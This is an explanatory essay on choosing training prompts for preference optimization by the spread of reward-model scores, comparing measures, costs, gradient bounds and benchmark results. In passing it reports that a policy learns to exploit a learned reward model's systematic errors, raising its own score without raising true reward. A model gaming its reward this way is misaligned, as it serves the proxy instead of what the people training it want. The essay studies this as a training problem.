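# Selecting language-model prompts by the spread of reward across sampled responses

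## How the spread of rewards is measured and used to choose prompts

Developers turn a language model into a useful assistant partly by training it on preference comparisons, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to a prompt. Comparisons cost money and training takes computing time, so developers want to use the prompts that improve the model most. One family of methods selects these prompts by reward spread. The developer samples several responses to each candidate prompt and scores them with a reward model, whose scores are meant to predict how much people will like each response. The developer then decides whether to keep the prompt in the training set based on how far apart its scores are.

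Researchers disagree about whether to choose prompts with a wide or a narrow spread of rewards. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts with the widest spread. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, reports better training on prompts with a narrow spread. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, test a different quantity, the disagreement between several reward models about the same responses. Some of the dispute comes from how spread is calculated, because measures that sound interchangeable can rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

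### From a pool of prompts to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the basic recipe in three steps. Developers train a model that can follow users' requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Prompt selection needs a reward model that already exists, often one that somebody else has published, and it comes before the developer builds a new preference dataset. With the settings of Guo and colleagues filled in, it runs like this:

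1. Take a pool of prompts. One of theirs is UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000.
2. Sample *N* responses to each prompt from the policy, meaning the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. They use *N* = 5.
3. Score every response with the reward model, in most of their experiments a published one with 8 billion parameters from the Skywork series.
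4. Reduce the scores for each prompt to a single measure of spread, and rank the prompts by it.
5. Keep some of them. The main experiments keep the top half, and one further experiment keeps the top tenth.
6. Form a preference pair for each surviving prompt: two responses, one of which will count as chosen and the other as rejected.
7. Obtain the label that says which is which, from a person, from a language model acting as judge, or from the reward model itself.
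8. Train the policy on the labelled pairs.

Other methods change how or when prompts are selected. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, a Google DeepMind project, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) by default draw prompts at random with probability proportional to the spread, rather than cutting the ranking at a fixed point. Prompts with a modest spread can therefore still be chosen. A language model then writes new variations on the selected prompts. Afrin and Shihab repeat the selection in every training round, using fresh responses from the current policy. A ranking made only at the start can become outdated, because a prompt whose responses initially varied in reward may no longer produce that variation after a round of training.

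The common default for step 6 is best-versus-worst pairing, in which the response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) also considers pairing the best response with a random one of the rest. The two methods are identical when *N* = 2. Guo and colleagues use best-versus-worst pairing in their main experiments and use the reward model's scores as the labels, so steps 6 and 7 become a single operation and no person is involved. A zero-spread prompt, one whose responses all receive the same score, has no best or worst response and needs a separate rule. Afrin and Shihab discard pairs whose scores tie or nearly tie and sample replacements.

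### From scores to preferences

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points because the probability is already close to 1.

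The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, one can therefore add any constant to all the scores for a prompt, and a different constant for each prompt, without changing how well the reward model fits its training data. A response that scores 5 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 3 on another. Adding a constant doesn't change the spread of scores for a prompt, so a developer can compare prompts by their spread even though comparing them by their average score would be doubtful.

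The training method in most of this work is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. It starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and defines an implicit reward for the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

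This number is positive when the policy has become more likely than the reference to give response $y$. The constant $\beta$, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.1 in their main runs, governs how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes, over pairs with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

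Lowering this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss does not include the reward model's scores, so it treats a pair scored 5 and 1 the same way as a pair scored 5.1 and 5.0. The spread of rewards can therefore affect DPO only through the choice of prompts and pairs to train on.

### Four measures

Write $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for the scores of the $N$ responses to one prompt and $\bar r$ for their average. Reward variance is the mean squared distance from that average:

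$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

*AIR* computes a variance of this kind from scores between 0 and 9 that several responses to the same instruction received.

The best-worst gap is simpler:

$$\text{Gap}(x) = \max_i r_i - \min_i r_i.$$

Under best-versus-worst pairing, the gap between the best and worst scores is also the training pair's margin, so selecting prompts by this gap in effect selects pairs by margin. Ye and colleagues use the gap by default when they train with DPO. They also define two related measures: the best score minus the average, $\max_i r_i - \bar r$, and the best score minus the second best.

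Preference variance, or PVar, is the measure that Guo and colleagues introduce. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to every pair of sampled responses and takes the variance of the resulting probabilities. Writing $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, they estimate it as

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(p_{ij} - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The average probability is exactly one half, because each pair counts in both directions and $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$. PVar is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when the reward model assigns every pair a probability close to 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues found values across nearly all of that range on two prompt collections.

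In their theory, the probabilities come from the policy's own implicit reward. In practice, they use the external reward model instead, because the implicit reward changes with every update. The implicit reward also can't be used to rank prompts before training, because the policy and the reference are then the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and so is every prompt's PVar.

Ensemble disagreement needs several reward models, say $J$ of them. A typical way to make an ensemble is that of Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*: copy one pretrained language model several times, give each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer that outputs a score, and train each copy on its own random resample of the human comparisons. Afrin and Shihab instead favour measuring how independent the members' errors really are, and they put the raw scores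 $s_j$ on a common scale before comparing them. Their measure for a prompt is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(r_j(x,y_i) - \bar r(x,y_i)\big)^2, \qquad r_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\tau_j},$$

where $\bar r(x,y_i)$ is the average over the reward models for response $y_i$, and $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are an offset and a scale for model $j$ that the developer estimates on separate data.

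Without that adjustment, $D$ can mean very little. If one reward model scores two responses 1 and 5, and another scores them 5 and 9, both prefer the same response by the same margin, but $D$ is 4. If the second model instead scores them 5 and 1, the two models rank the responses in opposite orders, and $D$ is still 4. The arbitrary constants that Eisenstein and colleagues describe therefore distort $D$, though they do not affect the other three measures. Subtracting one overall offset per model does not fully correct this, because a model's offset may differ from prompt to prompt. Afrin and Shihab include a separate term for this variation in their analysis. Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during training by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. When they examine how far reward models agree on five responses to a prompt, they compare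 rankings, which do not change when a constant is added to a model's scores.

The spread of rewards across responses can also vary separately from disagreement between reward models. If every reward model scores one response 1 and another 5, the spread is wide even though the models give identical scores.

### Two prompts with the same gap

Suppose two prompts have five responses each. The first prompt's responses score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, so four are equally poor and one is good. The second prompt's responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

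| Scores | Best-worst gap | Reward variance | Best minus average | PVar | PVar with all scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 4 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 0.093 | 0.058 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.129 | 0.057 |

The gap cannot separate them. Reward variance puts the prompt with the single good answer ahead, and PVar puts the evenly spaced prompt ahead.

The reversal happens because the sigmoid flattens as the gap between two scores grows. Five responses make ten pairs. With scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, six pairs are ties and add nothing to PVar, while the other four have a gap of 4 and add 0.232 each, close to the upper limit of 0.25. The average over all ten is 0.093. With evenly spaced scores from 1 to 5, four pairs have a gap of 1 and add 0.053 each, three have a gap of 2 and add 0.145 each, two have a gap of 3 and add 0.205 each, and one has a gap of 4 and adds 0.232.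 The average is 0.129. If the raw differences were squared instead, a gap of 4 would count sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. With the sigmoid it counts a little over four times as much, so many moderate differences can outweigh a few large ones.

If the good answer's score rises from 5 to 101, reward variance rises from 2.56 to 1,600, but PVar rises only from 0.093 to 0.100. A single extreme score can therefore put a prompt at the top of a ranking by variance or by gap, but not at the top of a ranking by PVar. PVar's resistance to extreme scores is useful if the score is a reward model error and a drawback if the response really is far better than the rest, and none of these formulas distinguishes the two cases.

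PVar also depends on the units of the scores, as the last column of the table shows. Halving every score narrowly reverses the order of the two prompts, and dividing the scores by ten puts the prompt with the single good answer further ahead, 0.0039 to 0.0031. Multiplying them by ten puts the evenly spaced prompt ahead, 0.25 to 0.10. When the differences between scores are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so PVar is nearly proportional to reward variance. When they are very large, every untied pair adds about 0.25, so PVar depends only on how many pairs are untied. Rescaling also changes the size of reward variance and the gap, but never the order in which they rank the prompts. Scores from a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula have a natural unit, since a difference of 1 is supposed to mean a 73 percent chance of preference. Scores from 0 to 9, like those in *AIR*,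 have no such unit, and anyone who computed PVar from them would have to choose one.

When a prompt's responses have similar rewards, both PVar and the reward variance are small, even if the rewards are high. Variance depends on the distances between scores and not on their level, so scores of 9.0, 9.1, 9.1, 9.1 and 9.2 have a variance of only 0.004. If the best and worst scores differ by $\delta$, the variance is at most $\delta^2/4$. The sigmoid's slope is never more than one quarter, so for five responses PVar never exceeds about 0.16 times the reward variance. Guo and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write, in introducing PVar, that responses with high but very similar rewards could have a low PVar and yet a high reward variance. The two measures differ when the gaps between scores are large, where the variance can be high while PVar is fairly low, as with the single good answer.

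The gap, variance and PVar are the same for four good answers and one failure (scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1) as for four failures and one good answer (1, 1, 1, 1 and 5), although the policy has more to learn in the second case. Ye and colleagues use measures related to the gap that do distinguish the two cases. One of these, the best score minus the average, is 0.8 for the prompt with one failure and 3.2 for the prompt with one good answer.

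Five responses is also a small sample. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the variance computed from five of them would have a standard error of about 70 percent of its typical value, so many of the prompts near the top of any ranking would be there by chance. Taking more samples makes the variance estimate more precise, but it also increases the expected gap between the best and worst scores, from 2.3 standard deviations for five normal draws to 3.1 for ten. Gaps from runs with different *N* are therefore not comparable.

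### What it costs to look first

A developer must generate several responses to a prompt before measuring the spread of their rewards. Choosing from 60,000 prompts with 5 samples each takes 300,000 generations, and as many passes through the reward model, before the developer buys any labels. Guo and colleagues allow responses of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so such a run could generate up to about 600 million tokens. If the developer then keeps a tenth of the prompts, 270,000 of the responses belong to discarded prompts, and the run has generated 50 responses for each prompt kept.

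Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the selection is meant to save, and there are two quite different answers.

One is human labels. Because human feedback is expensive, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats choosing prompts and responses for annotation as a problem of experimental design under a limited budget. The reward model screens the prompts, and people judge only those it selects. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that annotators need responses to compare, and that responses supplied with a dataset go out of date as the model improves, so part of the generation cost would arise even without selection. But selection raises the number of generations per labelled comparison from two to fifty. If one selected prompt is as useful for training as two random ones, selection saves money when a label costs more than 46 times as much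 as generating and scoring one response. If a selected prompt is as useful as ten random ones, a label only needs to cost about 3.3 times as much. Even the 46-fold threshold is probably easy to meet when a person has to read two long answers.

Selecting prompts can also save training compute. When the reward model supplies the labels, as in the main experiments of Guo and colleagues, scoring the responses already produces the labels, so they require no further work. Dropping half the prompts halves the number of training steps, but so does dropping half at random, which needs only 150,000 generations because no responses are sampled for the discarded prompts. Selection by spread therefore uses more compute to get a training set of a given size, and is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. Afrin and Shihab ask that comparisons between selected and random prompts match the number of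 generated tokens and judge calls, as well as the number of pairs. Otherwise, a larger budget might explain the gain.

Guo and colleagues simulate the label-saving case in the experiment that keeps the top tenth of prompts. They rank UltraFeedback's prompts by PVar and train on the response pairs and labels that came with the dataset. They describe those labels as human annotations, but UltraFeedback's makers obtained the ratings from GPT-4. They use the five sampled responses only to measure PVar, and train the policy on two other responses, written by other models. A wide spread among the sampled responses therefore does not guarantee that the labelled pair differs much in quality.

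Developers who select prompts by reward spread also have to choose how many responses to sample per prompt. Pukdee and colleagues, who study how to train reward models on pairs built around the best of *N* responses, advise a larger *N* when labels are the limiting resource and a smaller one when generation is. Their analysis doesn't cover ranking prompts, but selecting by spread involves the same tradeoff and requires more generation, because each increase in *N* adds a response for every prompt in the pool, including those later discarded.

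## The argument that prompts with similar rewards teach little

A developer might generate 300,000 responses just to rank prompts by the spread of their rewards. The usual justification is that a prompt barely changes the policy during training if all the responses the policy is likely to give earn about the same reward. For reinforcement learning, this is a theorem with a short proof. Guo and colleagues apply the argument to DPO, but there it has a gap that their theorems don't close.

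### Why the gradient shrinks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the policy's expected reward on each prompt,

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Training moves the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of $V$, the list of rates at which $V$ changes as each parameter changes. The length of that vector, its norm, measures how hard a prompt pulls on the policy. The parameters affect $V$ only through the probabilities of the responses, so

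$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. These directions average to zero under the policy, because probabilities sum to 1 and no change can make every response more likely at once. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards therefore leaves the gradient as it was, and subtracting the average gives

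$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - V(x))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Each response now counts by its distance from the average. If every likely response scores 0.9, or every one scores 0.1, all the distances are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. (GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, gets no reward signal at all from an exact tie.)

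In the smallest case there are two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy picks the good one with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. The slope of $V$ with respect to $z$ is then $p(1-p)$, which equals the reward variance. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The gradient is therefore just as small when the policy has almost everything to learn ($p = 0.01$) as when it has almost nothing left to learn ($p = 0.99$).

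Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma \cdot \text{STD}(x)^{2/3},$$

where STD is the standard deviation of the reward (the square root of reward variance), $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the model's raw next-token scores can change with its parameters. The proof picks a threshold $c$ and splits the responses by whether their reward lies within $c$ of the average. Those within $c$ contribute at most $2L\gamma c$, because their weights are small. Those further out can have large weights, but there can't be many of them. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, gives them a total probability of at most $\text{STD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most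 $4L\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ makes the two contributions add up to the stated bound.

The split isn't necessary. Each $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ has norm at most $2L\gamma$, so the formula with the average subtracted directly gives $\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 2L\gamma \cdot \text{STD}(x)$, which is always tighter on this reward scale. The exponent of two thirds is therefore not a law about how gradients shrink. The split matters here because Guo and colleagues borrow it.

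The bound applies to each prompt separately, so it bears on prompt selection. Adam, the usual training optimizer, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, which doesn't restore a low-spread prompt's share of that gradient. Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

They also tested for the effect on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by present standards. Three of the datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. In NarrativeQA (questions about a passage) and ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence), the pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its responses were equally bad. Under reinforcement learning, the correlation across training prompts between the initial spread of reward and the later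 change in average reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on reference answers, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

That correlation could also arise because a language model has so many possible responses that reinforcement learning may never sample a good one. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few labels, where they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They pretrained each classifier to divide its probability among several labels per example. For some examples they then rewarded only a label outside that set, so the classifier's likely answers all earned the same low reward. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. In a simplified linear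 model, they prove that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning and no faster than $\log(1/\text{STD})$ for supervised training.

So a low spread can mark a prompt that the policy does badly on but can't learn from with this training method. On NarrativeQA, a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not help. A supervised phase with 40 percent of the usual steps on 1 percent of the prompts reached 96 percent of the reward that the full phase gave. A developer who discards low-spread prompts may lose some that a few demonstrations would have made useful.

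### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Spread depends on the reward model as well as on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order $\overline{\text{Var}}^{\,-1/3}$, where $\overline{\text{Var}}$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, which could otherwise grow quickly. The lower bound applies both to the reward model's score and to the true reward that the model is supposed to approximate.

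Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely responses nearly the same score, and Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. A model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be much faster, provided it puts one good response far above everything else. (They prove this contrast for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response.)

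They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong published reward model, as a stand-in for true human preference. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the models on a common scale. The squeezed model was perfectly accurate and had a reward variance of 0.111. The other five had variances from 0.314 to 0.630, but ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under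 the learned models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the second correlation to 0.94. These figures come from about half a dozen reward models, so the exact values don't mean much, but the pattern fits the theory.

The support for selecting prompts is indirect, because these experiments varied the reward model and kept the prompts fixed. Razin and colleagues mention data selection only as something to investigate. Their theorem is still relevant, because dropping low-variance prompts raises the average variance and so relaxes the limit on training speed. They also found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the initial policy. A reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's responses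 but similar rewards to another's, so a ranking of prompts made with one policy may not suit another.

### The same argument for DPO

DPO doesn't maximize expected reward, so neither result applies to it directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, derives the gradient of the loss for one labelled pair:

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\big(1 - p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l)\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

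Here $p_\theta$ is the preference probability computed from the policy's own implicit reward. A step along the negative gradient increases the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

Theorem 4.1 of Guo and colleagues bounds the gradient for a whole prompt:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le C \cdot \text{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}, \qquad C = 8\beta L\gamma.$$

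The subscript marks the version of PVar computed from the implicit reward. The proof follows the 2023 one closely:

1. Choose a threshold $c$ and separate the pairs for which $p_\theta$ lies within $c$ of one half from the rest.
2. For the pairs near one half, the factor $1 - p_\theta$ is also near one half. The pulls of the two responses then nearly cancel on average, leaving at most $4\beta L\gamma c$.
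3. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs have a probability of at most $\text{PVar}_\theta[x]/c^2$. They contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma\,\text{PVar}_\theta[x]/c^2$.
4. The sum is smallest at $c = (2\,\text{PVar}_\theta[x])^{1/3}$, which gives a constant of about $7.56\beta L\gamma$. Guo and colleagues round it up to 8.

DPO can have nonzero gradients at the first training step, even though every implicit reward, and so every prompt's $\text{PVar}_\theta$, is still zero. The theorem would make all those gradients zero, so DPO could never start training. Suppose, for example, that a prompt has two equally likely responses and the labels always favour the same one. By the gradient formula, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds between them has size $\beta/2$, or 0.05 at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1.

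The proof of Theorem 4.1 goes wrong in its first line, which treats $y_w$ and $y_l$ as two independent draws from the policy. This makes the chosen and rejected responses interchangeable, so their contributions to the gradient cancel in step 2. In labelled preference data, better responses are chosen more often, so the contributions don't cancel and the theorem is false for such data. It bounds only the gradient of DPO trained on labels assigned at random, which just draws the policy back towards the reference.

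### Whether an external reward model rescues the argument

Guo and colleagues rank prompts with an external reward model $r_\phi$ and responses from the initial policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$. Their Theorem 4.2 is meant to connect that ranking to the gradient during training:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le C \cdot \big(\widehat{\text{PVar}}[x] + \Xi\big)^{1/3}.$$

The quantity $\widehat{\text{PVar}}$ is the one a developer can calculate. The error $\Xi$ is the sum of three terms:

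- **Policy against reward model:** $2\sup_y |\hat r_\theta(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y)|$, twice the largest difference between the policy's implicit reward and the external score over all possible responses.
- **Reward model against true reward:** $2\sup_y |r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|$, the same measure for the external score and the true reward $r^*$.
- **Drift of the policy:** six times the total variation distance between the current and initial distributions over response pairs. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

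Theorem 4.2 gets its bound by substituting into Theorem 4.1, so it has the same flaw. Even without the flaw, the error terms would be much larger than the estimate $\widehat{\text{PVar}}$. The factor $1 - p_\theta$ never exceeds 1, so the gradient norm can't exceed $4\beta L\gamma$, or $C/2$, for any prompt. Theorem 4.2 therefore adds information only when $\widehat{\text{PVar}} + \Xi$ is below one eighth. At the first step the implicit reward is zero, and the term comparing the policy with the reward model is twice the largest external score in absolute value. A developer can shrink this term by subtracting a constant from the scores, but never below the gap between the best and worst scores over all possible responses.

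The two prompts compared earlier had scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Even if every possible response scored between 1 and 5, this term would be at least 4 for both prompts. Their PVar values, 0.093 and 0.129, are small by comparison. With every other error set to zero, the bound is about $1.60C$ for each prompt, more than three times the ceiling that holds anyway.

Further training doesn't easily solve this problem. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward separates two responses by 4 points only after the policy has changed their relative odds by a factor of $e^{40}$. Training can bring the implicit reward closer to the external one only by moving the policy, which tends to increase the drift term. Guo and colleagues argue that DPO's pull towards the reference limits drift, and they take their good results as a sign that the errors are under control. But good results don't establish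 that this inequality is the reason for them.

The true-reward term is unnecessary. The proof compares the implicit reward with the true reward, then the true reward with the external one, and as written it gives a coefficient of 4 on the reward model's error, not the stated 2. Comparing the implicit and external rewards directly removes the term. The bound then doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, which is reasonable because the bound concerns the size of a step, not its correctness.

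A better argument for the external reward model starts from the labels. Let $q(y,y')$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and suppose that both responses are independent samples from the policy. Averaging the DPO gradient over the two possible labels gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(q - p_\theta)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big)\big].$$

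A pair matters to the extent that the labeller's preference differs from the one the policy already has. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for finite datasets: a training step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than the policy predicts, and a larger difference produces a larger update. At the first step $p_\theta$ is one half, so

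$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 4\beta L\gamma \sqrt{\text{PVar}_q[x]},$$

where $\text{PVar}_q$ is the preference variance of the labeller's probabilities. An external reward model can estimate this quantity if its preferences resemble the labeller's. Guo and colleagues present the external model as a practical substitute for the implicit reward, but at the start of training it is the better choice in principle too. Its advantage fades later. Once the policy has learned the labeller's preferences on a prompt, $q - p_\theta$ is small there however high the original PVar was.

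This repaired bound describes an average over many labels, but each label still produces a full-sized step. For example, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater prefers the higher-scored response 52 percent of the time when the score gap is 0.1 and 98 percent of the time when it is 4. The loss doesn't include the gap, so the first step on either pair can be equally large. Over many labels, the steps on the close pair mostly cancel, and the average step on the wide pair is about nineteen times as large if the responses are otherwise comparable.

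When the reward model itself supplies the labels, as in the main experiments of Guo and colleagues, even that cancellation disappears, because a response scored 5.1 is always preferred to one scored 5.0. The DPO gradient for a prompt with low PVar therefore need not be small, but the label depends on a tiny difference in score and may well be wrong. I think unreliable labels are a better reason than vanishing gradients for leaving such prompts out of DPO.

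### Gradient size and usefulness

All the sound bounds here are upper bounds. They show that a spread near zero keeps the average gradient small, but they don't show that a wide spread makes it large. Guo and colleagues justify choosing high-PVar prompts on the ground that a high PVar raises the upper bound on the gradient, but the gradient can stay small when its upper bound rises. Suppose a policy has one parameter per response and $K$ equally likely responses, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. The reward variance is 0.25 for every $K$, but the gradient norm is $1/(2\sqrt{K})$, which is 0.35 for two responses and 0.005 for ten thousand. Language models share parameters between responses, so their gradients may not shrink like this, but the example shows that variance alone doesn't determine the gradient's size. The theory therefore gives a reason to drop prompts at the very bottom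 of a ranking. It gives much less reason to prefer the top tenth to the middle, so that preference has to be tested by experiment.

Random noise also widens the measured spread of rewards without adding to the expected gradient. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient estimate, stays correct on average when noise with an average of zero is added to the rewards. *ReDit* (2025) nevertheless adds noise to rewards, citing the 2025 theorem of Razin and colleagues as evidence that more variance speeds up training, and reports faster convergence. If the noise does help, it must work through something other than a larger expected-reward gradient. Scaling up all the rewards also increases their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this did not change their results.

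The errors of a learned reward model do more damage than fresh noise, because the model makes the same error each time it scores the same response. They don't average out, and the policy learns to exploit them. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the training gradient $g$, the true reward changes by roughly

$$\eta\, g \cdot g^* = \eta\,\|g\|\,\|g^*\|\cos\alpha,$$

where $g^*$ is the gradient of the true reward and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two. Spread bears on $\|g\|$ and carries no information about $\alpha$. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, a larger gradient does more harm.

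One of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested in 2025, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest reward variance for every initial policy and the largest gain in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. Accuracy on a fixed test set offers only limited protection because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, a reward model also has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization pushes the policy toward.

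DPO can make large, unhelpful updates even when the labels are right. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that computing the gradient of a response's log-probability involves dividing by its probability, which strengthens updates on responses that are already unlikely. If the rejected response is already unlikely, training may keep lowering its probability and raise the relative probability of other responses, including ones that nobody compared.

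## Experiments in which high-spread prompts trained better models

The theory doesn't establish whether prompts near the top of a ranking by spread train a better model than prompts near the middle. Guo and colleagues tested this by splitting prompts by preference variance (PVar) and training a separate model on each part. Ye and colleagues used several measures of spread to pick prompts for rewriting, then trained on the results. Both groups report better models from prompts with widely spread rewards, but they disagree about which measure of spread to use.

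### Top, random and bottom halves

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with DPO. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena Conversations, a set of 33,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. They sampled and scored responses, then paired the best with the worst, as described earlier. For each model and prompt set, they ran DPO once on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, once on a random half, and once on the half with the lowest.

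The paper's example of a low-PVar prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", to which nearly every response is some version of yes. Its high-PVar example is a request for help hacking a computer, where some responses comply and others refuse.

They evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general instructions, and GPT-4-Turbo judges whether the model's answer is better than a reference answer. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

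| Model and prompts | Length-controlled win rate, % (top / random / bottom half) | Arena-Hard win rate, % (top / random / bottom half) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 34.9 / 34.8 | 32.2 / 31.0 / 30.7 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 33.6 / 32.9 | 30.0 / 28.8 / 29.2 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 31.0 / 30.1 | 19.6 / 17.7 / 18.8 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 29.1 / 28.2 | 20.4 / 18.0 / 16.7 |

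The top half beat the random half in every row on the length-controlled score, by 0.2 to 3.4 points and by 1.9 on average. On the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate, its lead averaged 1.2 points, with a tie for Mistral on UltraFeedback.

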